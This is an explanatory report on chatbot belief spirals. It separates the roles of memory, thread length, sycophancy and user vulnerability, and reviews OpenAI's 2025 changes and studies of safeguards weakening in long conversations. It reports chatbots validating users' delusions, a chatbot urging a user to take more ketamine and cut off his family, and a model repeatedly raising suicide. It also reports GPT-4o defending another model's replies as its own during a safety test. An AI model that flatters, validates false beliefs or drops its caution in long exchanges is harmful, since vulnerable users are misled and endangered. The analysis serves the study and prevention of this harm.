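# Memory, conversation length and sycophancy as causes of chatbot belief spirals

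## What is a chatbot belief spiral, and what would it take to separate its causes?

A chatbot belief spiral is a run of exchanges in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's commitment to a false belief. The user proposes an idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a firmer or grander version, which the chatbot supports too. A chatbot holds no beliefs, so its "commitment" means only that its replies increasingly take the idea for granted. The press began reporting such cases in spring 2025. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began by using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties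 with his family. By the time the paper was written, the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases, and press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

There are four competing explanations for belief spirals. The first is memory, the product feature that carries information from one conversation into the next. The second is the length of single conversations. The third is that companies have trained their models to agree too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a notorious example, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The fourth is the user's own vulnerability, such as past illness, lost sleep, drug use or isolation. All four can apply to the same person in the same week, so it is hard to say how much of the harm is due to memory.

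### Spirals, delusions and "AI psychosis"

The press usually calls these cases "AI psychosis". In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients when he began reading about it, but the wave never came. He and his co-authors regard the phrase as a media label, not a diagnosis, and he complains that people now attach it to any case where AI plays some part.

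Clinicians use "psychosis" to mean a broad loss of contact with reality, in which delusions occur together with hallucinations and disorganised thought and speech. Delusions are only one symptom, and the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines them as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The reported chatbot cases mostly fit this narrower term. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes them as centred on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically without the hallucinations and thought disorder of a primary psychotic illness. The paper, whose authors include psychiatrists, therefore uses the term "AI-associated delusions".

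The word "associated" also leaves open which way the causation runs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 users who reported psychological harm, uses "AI delusions" because the term describes a symptom without presuming a diagnosis. Usage has not settled, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) keeps the press term "AI psychosis" as shorthand.

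In *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), Augustin, Pollak and Morrin give the tightest clinical definition of AI-associated delusions, as persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot build up together through sustained interaction. This excludes mere over-trust in a chatbot and emotional harm in general. "Belief spiral" is a broader term, because someone who gives up a supposed discovery as soon as a friend points out the mistake had no delusion in the manual's sense but may well have gone through a spiral. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore's team attributes the escalation to the chatbot's endless attention and reassurance, which come without the pushback a friend or therapist would give.

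### What the model reads before it replies

A language model does not change while someone talks to it. Before every reply the product assembles one long text, and the model produces a continuation of that text. In ChatGPT it holds, roughly in this order:

1. OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, with any custom instructions the user has written;
2. if memory is on, text about the user that comes from earlier threads (a thread is one conversation, from its first message to its last);
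3. the thread so far, the user's messages and the chatbot's replies alike;
4. the user's new message.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than words. The original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so after a handful of exchanges it could no longer use the start of the conversation. GPT-4o's window is 128,000 tokens, and some newer models have windows of more than a million. The 116-turn test conversation used by Nicholls and colleagues was about 30,000 tokens long. At that rate, GPT-4o's window holds roughly 500 turns.

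Models pick up patterns as well as facts from the earlier messages in a thread, its accumulated context. Researchers call this ability to pick up patterns in-context learning. Nicholls and colleagues cite evidence that these patterns influence a model more as the context grows, and can override what it learned in training. A thread with 200 messages about a simulated universe contains 100 examples of a chatbot talking as if the universe were simulated, and the next reply tends to do the same.

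Memory affects the second item in the list, and ChatGPT has two kinds of it. Saved memories are short notes about the user, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Chat-history reference, which OpenAI announced on 10 April 2025 in an update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, draws on all past conversations and needs no request from the user. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones".

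OpenAI has not published the exact form of the added text, but outsiders have got the model to reproduce it. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* that in spring 2025 the text included, besides the saved notes, a profile of the user's preferences, summaries of notable past topics, and a list of about 40 recent chats. For each chat, the list gave the time, a short title and every message the user had typed, but none of the chatbot's replies. He warns that the model may have invented some details, though he checked them on two accounts. If he is right, chat-history reference in 2025 carried over the user's half of a spiral word for word and the chatbot's half only through summaries.

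The inserted text can affect responses in unexpected ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and received one with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a town he had mentioned in earlier chats. Memory also works differently across products. ChatGPT, as Willison notes elsewhere, automatically adds details of past conversations to every new one, whereas Anthropic's Claude had a memory that the model consulted through search tools, so users could see when it did. The feature also keeps changing. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a background process that condenses many chats into a continually updated summary. Findings about one version of memory may therefore not hold for another.

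With memory off, a new thread clears the accumulated context, and the model starts from the standing instructions, any custom instructions and the first message. Whatever the setting, OpenAI reserves limited safety uses of earlier context in rare, high-risk situations. With memory on, a new thread still clears the full exchange, but the model also receives a condensed version of past conversations. Turning off chat-history reference leaves saved memories in place, and deleting a chat does not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. Readers of a case report therefore can't tell much about what the model read in a new chat unless the report also gives the settings.

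Starting a new conversation does not reset the model's training or the user's belief, whatever the settings. Users can also carry text across by hand. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

### Sycophancy, as praise and as validation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user even when this makes its replies less accurate. It arises largely from training on human feedback, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and the training then makes such replies more frequent. Sycophancy includes both praise, which flatters the user or the idea, and validation, which treats the user's false premise as true, with or without a compliment. Suppose a man writes that the number plates of passing cars carry messages for him.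 Replying "You have a remarkable eye for patterns" would be praise, while replying "The third plate probably answers the first" would be validation.

The distinction between validation and praise matters because a company could cut the compliments from its model without reducing the dangerous behaviour. Nicholls and colleagues had raters score replies from 0 to 3 on each, and found that praise did not rise and fall consistently with the risky behaviours. The original 2024 release of GPT-4o averaged 2.13 for validation and only 1.00 for praise. They use "sycophancy" to mean praise alone, which is narrower than the sense used here. Augustin and colleagues complain that writers on these delusions use the word for several things, including agreeing with a belief, elaborating it, gushing and mirroring the user's mood.

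### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and amplifiers

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome never happens. A sufficient cause brings the outcome about whenever it is present. Most causes in medicine are neither: smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, yet many smokers escape it and some non-smokers do not. An amplifier, in the same way, makes a spiral likelier or worse without being needed for one. (Torous and his co-authors use "amplifier" more narrowly, for a chatbot that worsens an existing illness, and "catalyst" for one that sets off symptoms in a person with no history of them.)

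Memory alone is not enough to cause a belief spiral. OpenAI provides it to hundreds of millions of people, and the company estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have shown those signs anyway.

The simulation by Chandra and colleagues helps answer whether memory is necessary. Its simulated user starts at even odds on whether a statement is true, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports on one. An impartial bot picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming the bot is impartial. A spiral is a rise in her confidence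 in the false answer, and it counts as catastrophic if she reaches 99% confidence within 100 rounds.

In the model's main setting, each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. To get from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the false belief, the user needs twelve more misleading messages than accurate ones, since 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130 and to the eleventh only about 86. With an impartial bot, that almost never happened. With a bot that was sycophantic in every reply, it happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations; in the other half, the user's early opinions leaned towards the truth and the bot backed those. A bot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also produced spirals, but fewer. In this model, sycophancy makes spirals more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

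The same simulation also bears on memory, though it was not designed to test it. The bot stores nothing and reads no earlier messages; it reacts only to the opinion the user has just given. Anything that carries over between rounds is in the user's mind. Spirals still occur, so neither memory nor accumulated context is necessary in principle. But an ideal reasoner with one yes-or-no question is very different from a sleepless person, so the result shows only that spirals are possible without them. Nicholls and colleagues argue that these delusions could not have taken the form they have without the growth of context windows and memory. That is compatible with the simulation because it concerns the form of the delusions. A months-long relationship with a named chatbot persona needs continuity that a single false belief may not need.

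### Why heavy use confounds everything

Comparing people who use a chatbot's memory with people who don't would not reliably show whether memory amplifies belief spirals, because people who are already vulnerable to delusions may also use chatbots more heavily. A person on the edge of a manic episode sleeps little, sees few friends and writes to the chatbot all night, so his threads grow long and memory has more to store. He would also be more likely than others to become deluded even without the chatbot. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that in cases where a chatbot does seem to have set off new symptoms, he often sees overuse, sleepless nights and social isolation, which can by themselves push a predisposed person into psychosis. Vulnerability is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes the two look causally linked.

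A hypothetical example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 users are vulnerable and have a 1 in 100 chance of a spiral, while the others have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose also that memory has no effect on spirals, but 80% of vulnerable users keep it on, compared with 40% of the rest. There would be about 84 spirals among the 44,000 people with memory on and about 25 among the 56,000 with it off. The rate would be about four times as high with memory on, only because vulnerable users are more likely to keep it on.

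The belief can also lead to more chatbot use, since someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious has a reason to keep talking to it. Moore and colleagues found that messages declaring romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, occurred much more often in longer conversations. They note that such topics could promote over-engagement or result from it.

Comparing users who write the same amount removes at least some of the confounding by heavy use, but it may also remove some of memory's real effect. A chatbot that remembers a user's name, troubles and supposed discoveries is more pleasant to return to than one that has forgotten them. If memory draws people back and the extra hours worsen the spiral, then memory has caused harm by increasing the amount of conversation, and comparing users who write the same amount hides that harm. Researchers therefore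 need to estimate both memory's effect at a fixed amount of conversation and its total effect, which includes its effect on how much people converse.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Even perfect data would not give a single figure for memory's share of the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that memory doubles the risk of a spiral, sycophancy triples it, and both together multiply it by six.

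| Product (invented numbers) | Spirals per 100,000 heavy users |
|---|---|
| No memory, not sycophantic | 10 |
| Memory only | 20 |
| Sycophancy only | 30 |
| Memory and sycophancy | 60 |

In this example, a product with both memory and sycophancy produces 60 cases. Removing memory leaves 30, which prevents 50% of them. Removing sycophancy leaves 20, which prevents 67%. The arithmetic is correct even though the two "shares" add up to 117%.

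The surplus comes from cases that need both causes. Of the 60 cases, 10 would occur anyway, memory alone adds 10, and sycophancy alone adds 20. The remaining 20 arise only when both causes are present. Removing either one prevents them, so they are counted in each cause's share. Removing both prevents 50 cases, or 83%. If the two effects had simply added up, the combined product would have produced 40 cases, with 25% due to memory, 50% due to sycophancy, and 25% that would occur anyway.

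The order of repairs matters for the same reason. If the company fixes the sycophancy first, cases fall from 60 to 20, and switching off memory then prevents only 10 more, or 17% of the original total. If it switches off memory first, that step prevents 50%. Both percentages are correct, but the 17% measures what memory adds to a chatbot that isn't sycophantic, and the 50% measures what it adds to one that is. Memory's share also depends on how many people have the feature. If only half the users of the sycophantic product had memory on, the average would be 45 cases per 100,000, and switching it off for everyone would prevent a third of them. Any claim about memory's share is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the users and what else is held constant.

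### The experiment that would separate the causes

The standard way to separate causes that act together is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of them. Here, combining memory (on or off), thread length (short or long) and model (more or less sycophantic) would give eight versions of the product. Researchers would randomly assign users to these versions, separately for people with and without known risk factors. Random assignment breaks the link between vulnerability and heavy use of memory, because users' habits no longer determine who gets the feature. Testing every combination would also show whether memory does the same harm in all conditions or only with a sycophantic model.

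To separate the effects of conversation length and memory, such a trial could have every participant write 200 messages. One group would write them in a single thread, another in ten threads of 20 with memory on, and a third in ten threads of 20 with memory off. Comparing the first group with the third isolates the effect of accumulated context. Comparing the second with the third isolates the effect of memory when the number of messages is fixed. To measure the harm that memory does by drawing people back, the researchers would have to run the trial again with no limit on messages.

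Nobody is likely to run the full experiment. No ethics board would let researchers assign vulnerable people to a chatbot expected to feed delusions. The rarity of the outcome is nearly as great an obstacle. Telling a risk of 20 in 100,000 from one of 10 in 100,000, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 235,000 people in each group, and only chatbot companies have that many users.

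Researchers can still run parts of the design on models alone. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models using a conversation in which a researcher had played a user slipping into delusion. They gave each model none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, then sent the same test messages. With more context, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer ones. The effect of length depended on the model, and studies that vary one factor at a time cannot detect this kind of interaction. But the experiment had no memory condition and no human subjects, so it measured the models' replies but not their effect on people's beliefs.

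Without the full trial, researchers can still work out what they would expect to see if each proposed cause were the main one, then look for situations where those expectations differ.

| Main cause | Spirals should become rarer when | Spirals should stay about as common when |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | users switch memory off but write as much as before to the same model | users open new threads and leave memory on |
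| Thread length | users open new threads often, whatever the memory setting | users switch memory off but carry on in the same long thread |
| Sycophancy | the company installs a less sycophantic model and changes nothing else | users open new threads or switch memory off |
| Vulnerability | fewer people at risk use the product | the company changes the memory feature, the thread limit or the model |

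The best test for memory is to start a new thread in the middle of a spiral, once with memory on and once with it off. If the new thread helps even with memory on, the length of the old thread was a major cause. If it helps only with memory off, the text that memory inserts was a major cause. If it helps under neither setting, the cause is more likely the model or the user, and switching the same user to another model can show which.

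## What do the dates of OpenAI's 2025 changes show?

Between 10 and 29 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory, made its main model more sycophantic, and then withdrew the new model. Some families of people who went through a belief spiral date the trouble to the memory launch. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard links the rise in reports to the model update. The two changes came only two weeks apart, and no one outside OpenAI has dates exact enough to choose between these accounts.

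### What changed, and for whom

OpenAI began testing saved memories in ChatGPT in February 2024 and released them to free and paying users that September. The big change of April 2025 let ChatGPT refer to a user's past chats. OpenAI released this feature first to individual subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans, and promised it to organisations on the Team, Enterprise and Edu plans within a few weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the updates to GPT-4o, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of the late-April update and its withdrawal.

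| Date | What changed | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | First test of saved memories | A small portion of free and Plus users |
| 5 September 2024 | Saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o: more recent training data, more emoji | Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o: better at coding and at guessing what the user means | Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
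| 10 April 2025 | Chat-history reference | Plus and Pro subscribers outside Europe |
| 24–25 April 2025 | GPT-4o: noticeably more sycophantic, with a change in when it saves memories | Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| 28–29 April 2025 | GPT-4o: return to the late-March version | Free users first, then subscribers |
| 3 June 2025 | A lighter form of chat-history reference | Free users |

OpenAI's announcement of 10 April doesn't name the countries left out of the memory rollout. *OpenAI rolls out improved memory feature in ChatGPT*, a news report on Investing.com, lists the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. In *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Czech user complains that the company's FAQ excludes the whole European Economic Area. By June the feature had reached Europe in some form. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory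 feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that Europeans saw a prompt before it came on, while users elsewhere got it automatically if they already had memory enabled.

Several of these dates are less exact than they look in the table. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* reported that Pro subscribers would get chat-history reference first and Plus subscribers later, whereas OpenAI's announcement names both plans together, so individual subscribers may have received it on different days. A small number of users had the sycophantic model before 24 April, because OpenAI first tried it in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares how they respond. On the night of Sunday 27 April, a day before the withdrawal began, the company rewrote the model's standing instructions to curb its sycophancy. Most people therefore used the model with its original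 instructions for about three days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports an announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that free users were back on the old version by 29 April and that subscribers would follow later that day.

The two supposed causes also overlap, because the late-April update changed when GPT-4o saves memories. OpenAI released two other models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April, between the two changes. A spiral dated to "the middle of April" could therefore be matched to any of at least three product changes.

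### The case for the memory launch

*Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, a June 2026 Futurism article by Maggie Harrison Dupré, bases its case for memory on the recollections of people who lived through spirals or watched them. One man has since split from his wife, who believes that she discovered powerful spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He spoke by phone with another man who was losing his wife to similar beliefs. When he mentioned the date of the memory launch, the other man exclaimed that it "aligns perfectly".

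People who had recovered from spirals told Harrison Dupré that, with the change, ChatGPT suddenly seemed like a close friend who really knew them. Some now think this intimacy was manipulative. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, spent about six months obsessed with the chatbot. He had told it about his childhood in an abusive religious community, and it took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He says he has no logical explanation for its hold on him "other than the long-term memory".

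The family of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide after long and emotional conversations with ChatGPT, makes a similar claim in a lawsuit. They argue that GPT-4o's expanded memory deepened his intimacy with the chatbot. In the logs of his last conversation, ChatGPT draws on earlier ones about his childhood and interests. The family blames memory in combination with sycophancy and the model's humanlike manner.

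These accounts make it plausible that memory shaped what the chatbot wrote and how close people felt to it. Only the husbands compare dates, and their phone call is weaker evidence than it sounds. One man supplied the date and the other recognised it, and an upheaval with no single first day is easy to match to a suggested date. Coincidence would also produce many such matches. If 300 spirals, about as many as the Human Line Project had on file, had begun at an even rate throughout 2025, about 23 would have begun in the four weeks from 10 April even if memory had no effect. Any two of those 23 families could have compared dates and found the same match. About half of the 23 spirals would have begun on or after 24 April, and would fit the sycophantic update just as well.

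Harrison Dupré doesn't say whether either husband's wife paid for ChatGPT. According to the OpenAI FAQ that Willison quoted in May 2025, ChatGPT could refer to past chats only for Plus and Pro users, while free users had just saved memories. If one of the wives had a free account, the April launch did not change her chatbot, and the exact match in timing was a coincidence. Harrison Dupré also acknowledges that people have had similar crises with Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI, and that some of those who spiralled with ChatGPT blame the late-April model.

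### The case for the sycophantic update

In a 2023 editorial, Østergaard, who heads a research unit at Aarhus University Hospital, warned that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He illustrated the risk with imagined patients because there were no verified cases. He returned to the subject in a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), which he submitted on 24 July. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, he argued there that reports of such cases had risen dramatically since April 2025 and that the turning point was the GPT-4o update of 25 April.

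Østergaard measured the rise by the emails he received from users and worried relatives, and by the number of people reading his 2023 editorial. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that monthly views of the editorial went from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, alongside a spike in news coverage. Both measures track attention, which can rise months after a crisis begins. For example, a relative who read about "AI psychosis" in June, looked up the psychiatrist who predicted it and wrote to him about a crisis that began in February would add to both counts in June.

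The jump in readers also came at least a month after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model, and at about the time it gave free users a lighter form of chat-history reference. If this timing were good evidence about causes, it would point to memory at least as strongly as to the April update. It is more likely that the readers came from newspaper coverage.

Reports lag behind the spirals they describe, and the delay varies widely. A user may talk to the chatbot for weeks before the belief takes hold, and the family may take weeks more to notice. Then somebody has to contact a doctor or a journalist, who has to check the story. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues collected 17 detailed cases from news articles published from April to June 2025 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). The earliest of those articles can hardly describe spirals that began after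 25 April. If the delay between onset and report ranges from a few weeks to several months, two causes that started two weeks apart will produce almost the same pattern of reports over time.

Press attention distorts the curve further, because after the first stories other families have a name for what happened to them and someone to tell. Reports can then multiply even if the rate of new spirals stays flat. Østergaard doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He calls the link a hypothesis that urgently needs testing and proposes, among other tests, experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that there are more and more anecdotes but that evidence is lacking.

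### What happened before April and after the withdrawal

March 2025 is the most informative month, though it plays little part in either argument. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails that month from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, recalls this as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

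In March, OpenAI had not yet launched chat-history reference, which came on 10 April, or the model released on 25 April. If even some of those emails came from people in belief spirals, as their content suggests but doesn't prove, then spirals began before both changes and neither was necessary to start one. Memory in general could still be a cause, since saved memories had been available since the previous September.

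If the late-April update alone were to blame, new spirals should have become rare in May, after OpenAI withdrew it, but there is no sign that they did. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* dates Eugene Torres's belief that he was living in a false universe to May, after weeks of conversation. The update was available for only five days, so a spiral that took weeks can't have happened entirely on that model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT went on acting as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. They don't break these cases down by month, so we can't tell from them whether crises became less frequent after the withdrawal.

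This does not show that sycophancy matters little, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI described that version as having "more balanced responses", but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The withdrawal therefore tested a reduction in sycophancy from extreme to considerable, and does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had removed most of it.

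Withdrawing the sycophantic model also did not remove the replies it had already written. Threads from late April still contained them in May, and the restored version took them as input when a user continued the thread. For subscribers outside Europe, chat-history reference could carry some of the same material into new threads. Torres may have had such replies in his history, since his weeks of conversation before the conviction took hold could reach back into April. A cleaner test, which nobody appears to have published, would be to count spirals among people who first opened a ChatGPT account in May, because they had neither threads nor memories from the sycophantic model. If spirals were as common among them as among comparable newcomers in early April, the late-April model would have contributed little.

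Memory stayed on throughout, and spirals continued, as we would expect if memory were the main cause. We would also expect this if the main cause were an agreeable late-March model, long threads or users' vulnerability. OpenAI changed none of these on 29 April, so we can't use the withdrawal to distinguish between them.

### The staggered launch as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, some people receive something and others don't, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can compare the two groups almost as if they had assigned them at random. The launch of chat-history reference comes close to this. In April 2025, American subscribers had the feature but British subscribers did not. Access was not based on users' state of mind, and both groups used the same GPT-4o, including the sycophantic version in the last week of the month.

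It is better to compare how much each country changed after the launch, a method known as difference-in-differences, than to compare only their rates afterwards, because Americans and Britons may differ in how often they show signs of delusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 in every 100,000 American subscribers wrote messages that suggested a delusion in the four weeks before 10 April and 90 did in the four weeks after it, while the British figure rose from 50 to 65. The British rise of 15 is attributed to whatever affected both countries, such as the sycophantic update. Subtracting it from the American rise of 30 leaves 15 in every 100,000 as the estimate of memory's total effect, including any that comes from heavier use.

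The estimate holds only if the two countries would have changed in parallel without the feature. Comparing free users is one way to check this, because none of them had chat-history reference before June in either country. If American free users also worsened more than British ones in April, something other than the feature was affecting the American results, perhaps American news or a surge of new American users.

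OpenAI would have to sort people by the plan they had on 9 April, because people who subscribed later to get the new memory, as the Czech user on the company's forum wanted to, may be unusually attached to their chatbot. For the same reason, the comparison should cover all eligible subscribers, including those who had turned memory off. Leaving them out would bring back the confounding that the design is meant to avoid. If three-quarters of the American subscribers in the example had memory on, an excess of 15 per 100,000 across the whole group would mean an excess of 20 per 100,000 among those with it on.

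From 10 to 23 April, American subscribers had the new memory with the late-March model, and almost no one had the sycophantic late-April update yet. Those two weeks are the only period that separates the effect of memory from that of the update, but they are a short window for a process that often takes weeks. A longer window would include more spirals, but also the sycophantic model. The comparison between the two countries would still be fair because both received that model, but it would partly measure what memory adds to an extremely sycophantic chatbot.

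Another starting date is 3 June, when free users received chat-history reference. The release notes record no new version of GPT-4o between the withdrawal and the arrival of GPT-5 in August, so the main model did not change at the same time. A sharp increase in spirals among free users outside Europe in the following weeks would therefore be hard to blame on sycophancy. The lack of an increase would be harder to interpret, because the free version provided only what OpenAI calls "short term continuity", while Plus and Pro subscribers had much more.

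All of this requires a measure of spirals that doesn't depend on press coverage, and only OpenAI has the data for one. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress in spring 2025, but later that year its safety team searched a sample, which produced its 0.07% estimate for psychosis or mania. It could apply the same method to whatever conversations it still holds from March to July. At that base rate, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 34,000 users in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1.2 million in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%. Comparing changes over time would take more. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it could probably manage the first comparison easily and perhaps the second.

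OpenAI appears not to have published any comparison of this kind. In May 2025 it wrote that memory worsens the effects of sycophancy "in some cases" and that it had no evidence of a broad effect, but it didn't say what it had compared. Outsiders have no access to the logs, but the groups that collect cases could make a rough comparison by recording each user's country and plan, and the week in which the belief took hold. Chat-history reference can't have caused a spiral that took hold in a free user in April, or in a British subscriber in the first days after the launch, although saved memories may have contributed.

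## What does a long conversation do to a chatbot's safeguards?

On 26 August 2025, four months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might respond to a user's first mention of suicide by giving a hotline number, as it should, yet much later in the conversation give an answer that OpenAI trained it to avoid.

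OpenAI was by then facing a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. According to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times more often than he did. If the count is right, most mentions of suicide in the conversation text available to the model came from its own replies.

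A long conversation changes only the text the model reads and leaves its training intact, so "degrade" is a loose word for what happens to the safeguards. Starting a new thread should therefore restore them at once, unless memory or the user brings the old material back.

In August, OpenAI did not say how many messages make a conversation long, how often the safeguards fail in one, or which of its models have the problem. Two months later it claimed, as The Decoder reports, that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI also did not discuss in August whether memory weakens the safeguards. The closest it came was to mention research into keeping the model's behaviour sound "across multiple conversations", so that a user who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another still gets an appropriate response. In that case, carrying information over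 would protect the user.

The admission is about suicide and may not extend to delusions. The post's only example of a delusional user does not involve a long conversation. After two nights without sleep, he believes he is invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT may not recognize the danger and may reinforce the idea by responding with curiosity. Earlier that month, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and had begun reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

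### How earlier messages change later replies

Often a model's only evidence about a user is the text of the conversation. A message about glitches in reality might come from a novelist, a philosophy student or someone who is losing touch with reality, and each calls for a different reply. Earlier messages make one reading more likely than the others, and very little text can be enough. Nicholls and colleagues sent xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast a declaration of love with no conversation before it, and Grok replied that it had no emotions. When they added a name for the chatbot and a reference to shared discoveries, it declared its love in return. Before some of its most harmful replies, Grok had generated a note that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was.

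The model also tends to continue the pattern of the chatbot's earlier replies, even if another model wrote them, because the format of the text doesn't show who wrote them. In their main experiment, Nicholls and colleagues gave GPT-4o a conversation in which another model had written the chatbot's replies and taken the name "Anima". GPT-4o carried on as Anima, and when a message revealed that the conversation was a safety test and asked for an assessment, it defended the replies as its own.

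Early instructions can lose influence as a conversation grows. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weight the parts of its text, and the weights add up to 1, so any weight on new text leaves less for the old. If the standing instructions were 500 tokens long and every token counted equally, they would carry a third of the weight after 1,000 tokens of conversation and less than 2% after 30,000. Real models do not weight tokens equally, but experiments also suggest that instructions lose influence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2-70B converse with itself and found that it drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. They suggested that this happened because attention to the instructions decays, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

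When instructions fade, the model's trained habits remain. In the 100-turn experiments of *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less so, and models told to be cold became warmer and more humanlike. Both groups moved towards their default behaviour. A safeguard that exists only as instructions, such as OpenAI's April rewrite of GPT-4o's standing instructions, could therefore wear off in a long thread and leave the trained tendency to agree. But fading instructions cannot explain why a model would abandon caution it learned in training. For that to happen, the accumulated text has to pull the model away from its defaults.

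### How far text can move a model

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, had it converse or read for a while, and then asked the question again to measure how much its position had changed. In the conversations, a second model argued against the first model's position for ten rounds, either on a moral dilemma or on whether to comply with a risky request. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after an open debate, and in 72.7% when its opponent relied on factual information. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases, respectively, partly because it often refused the risky requests and tended to persuade its opponent instead.

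The team also tracked the models' actions by giving them tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position. A model that had argued about veganism, for example, might have to pick a restaurant. The models' stated positions shifted early in the conversation, while their actions kept changing with more rounds. If the same happens in a belief spiral, a chatbot could start talking as if a delusion were true well before it starts recommending that the user act on it.

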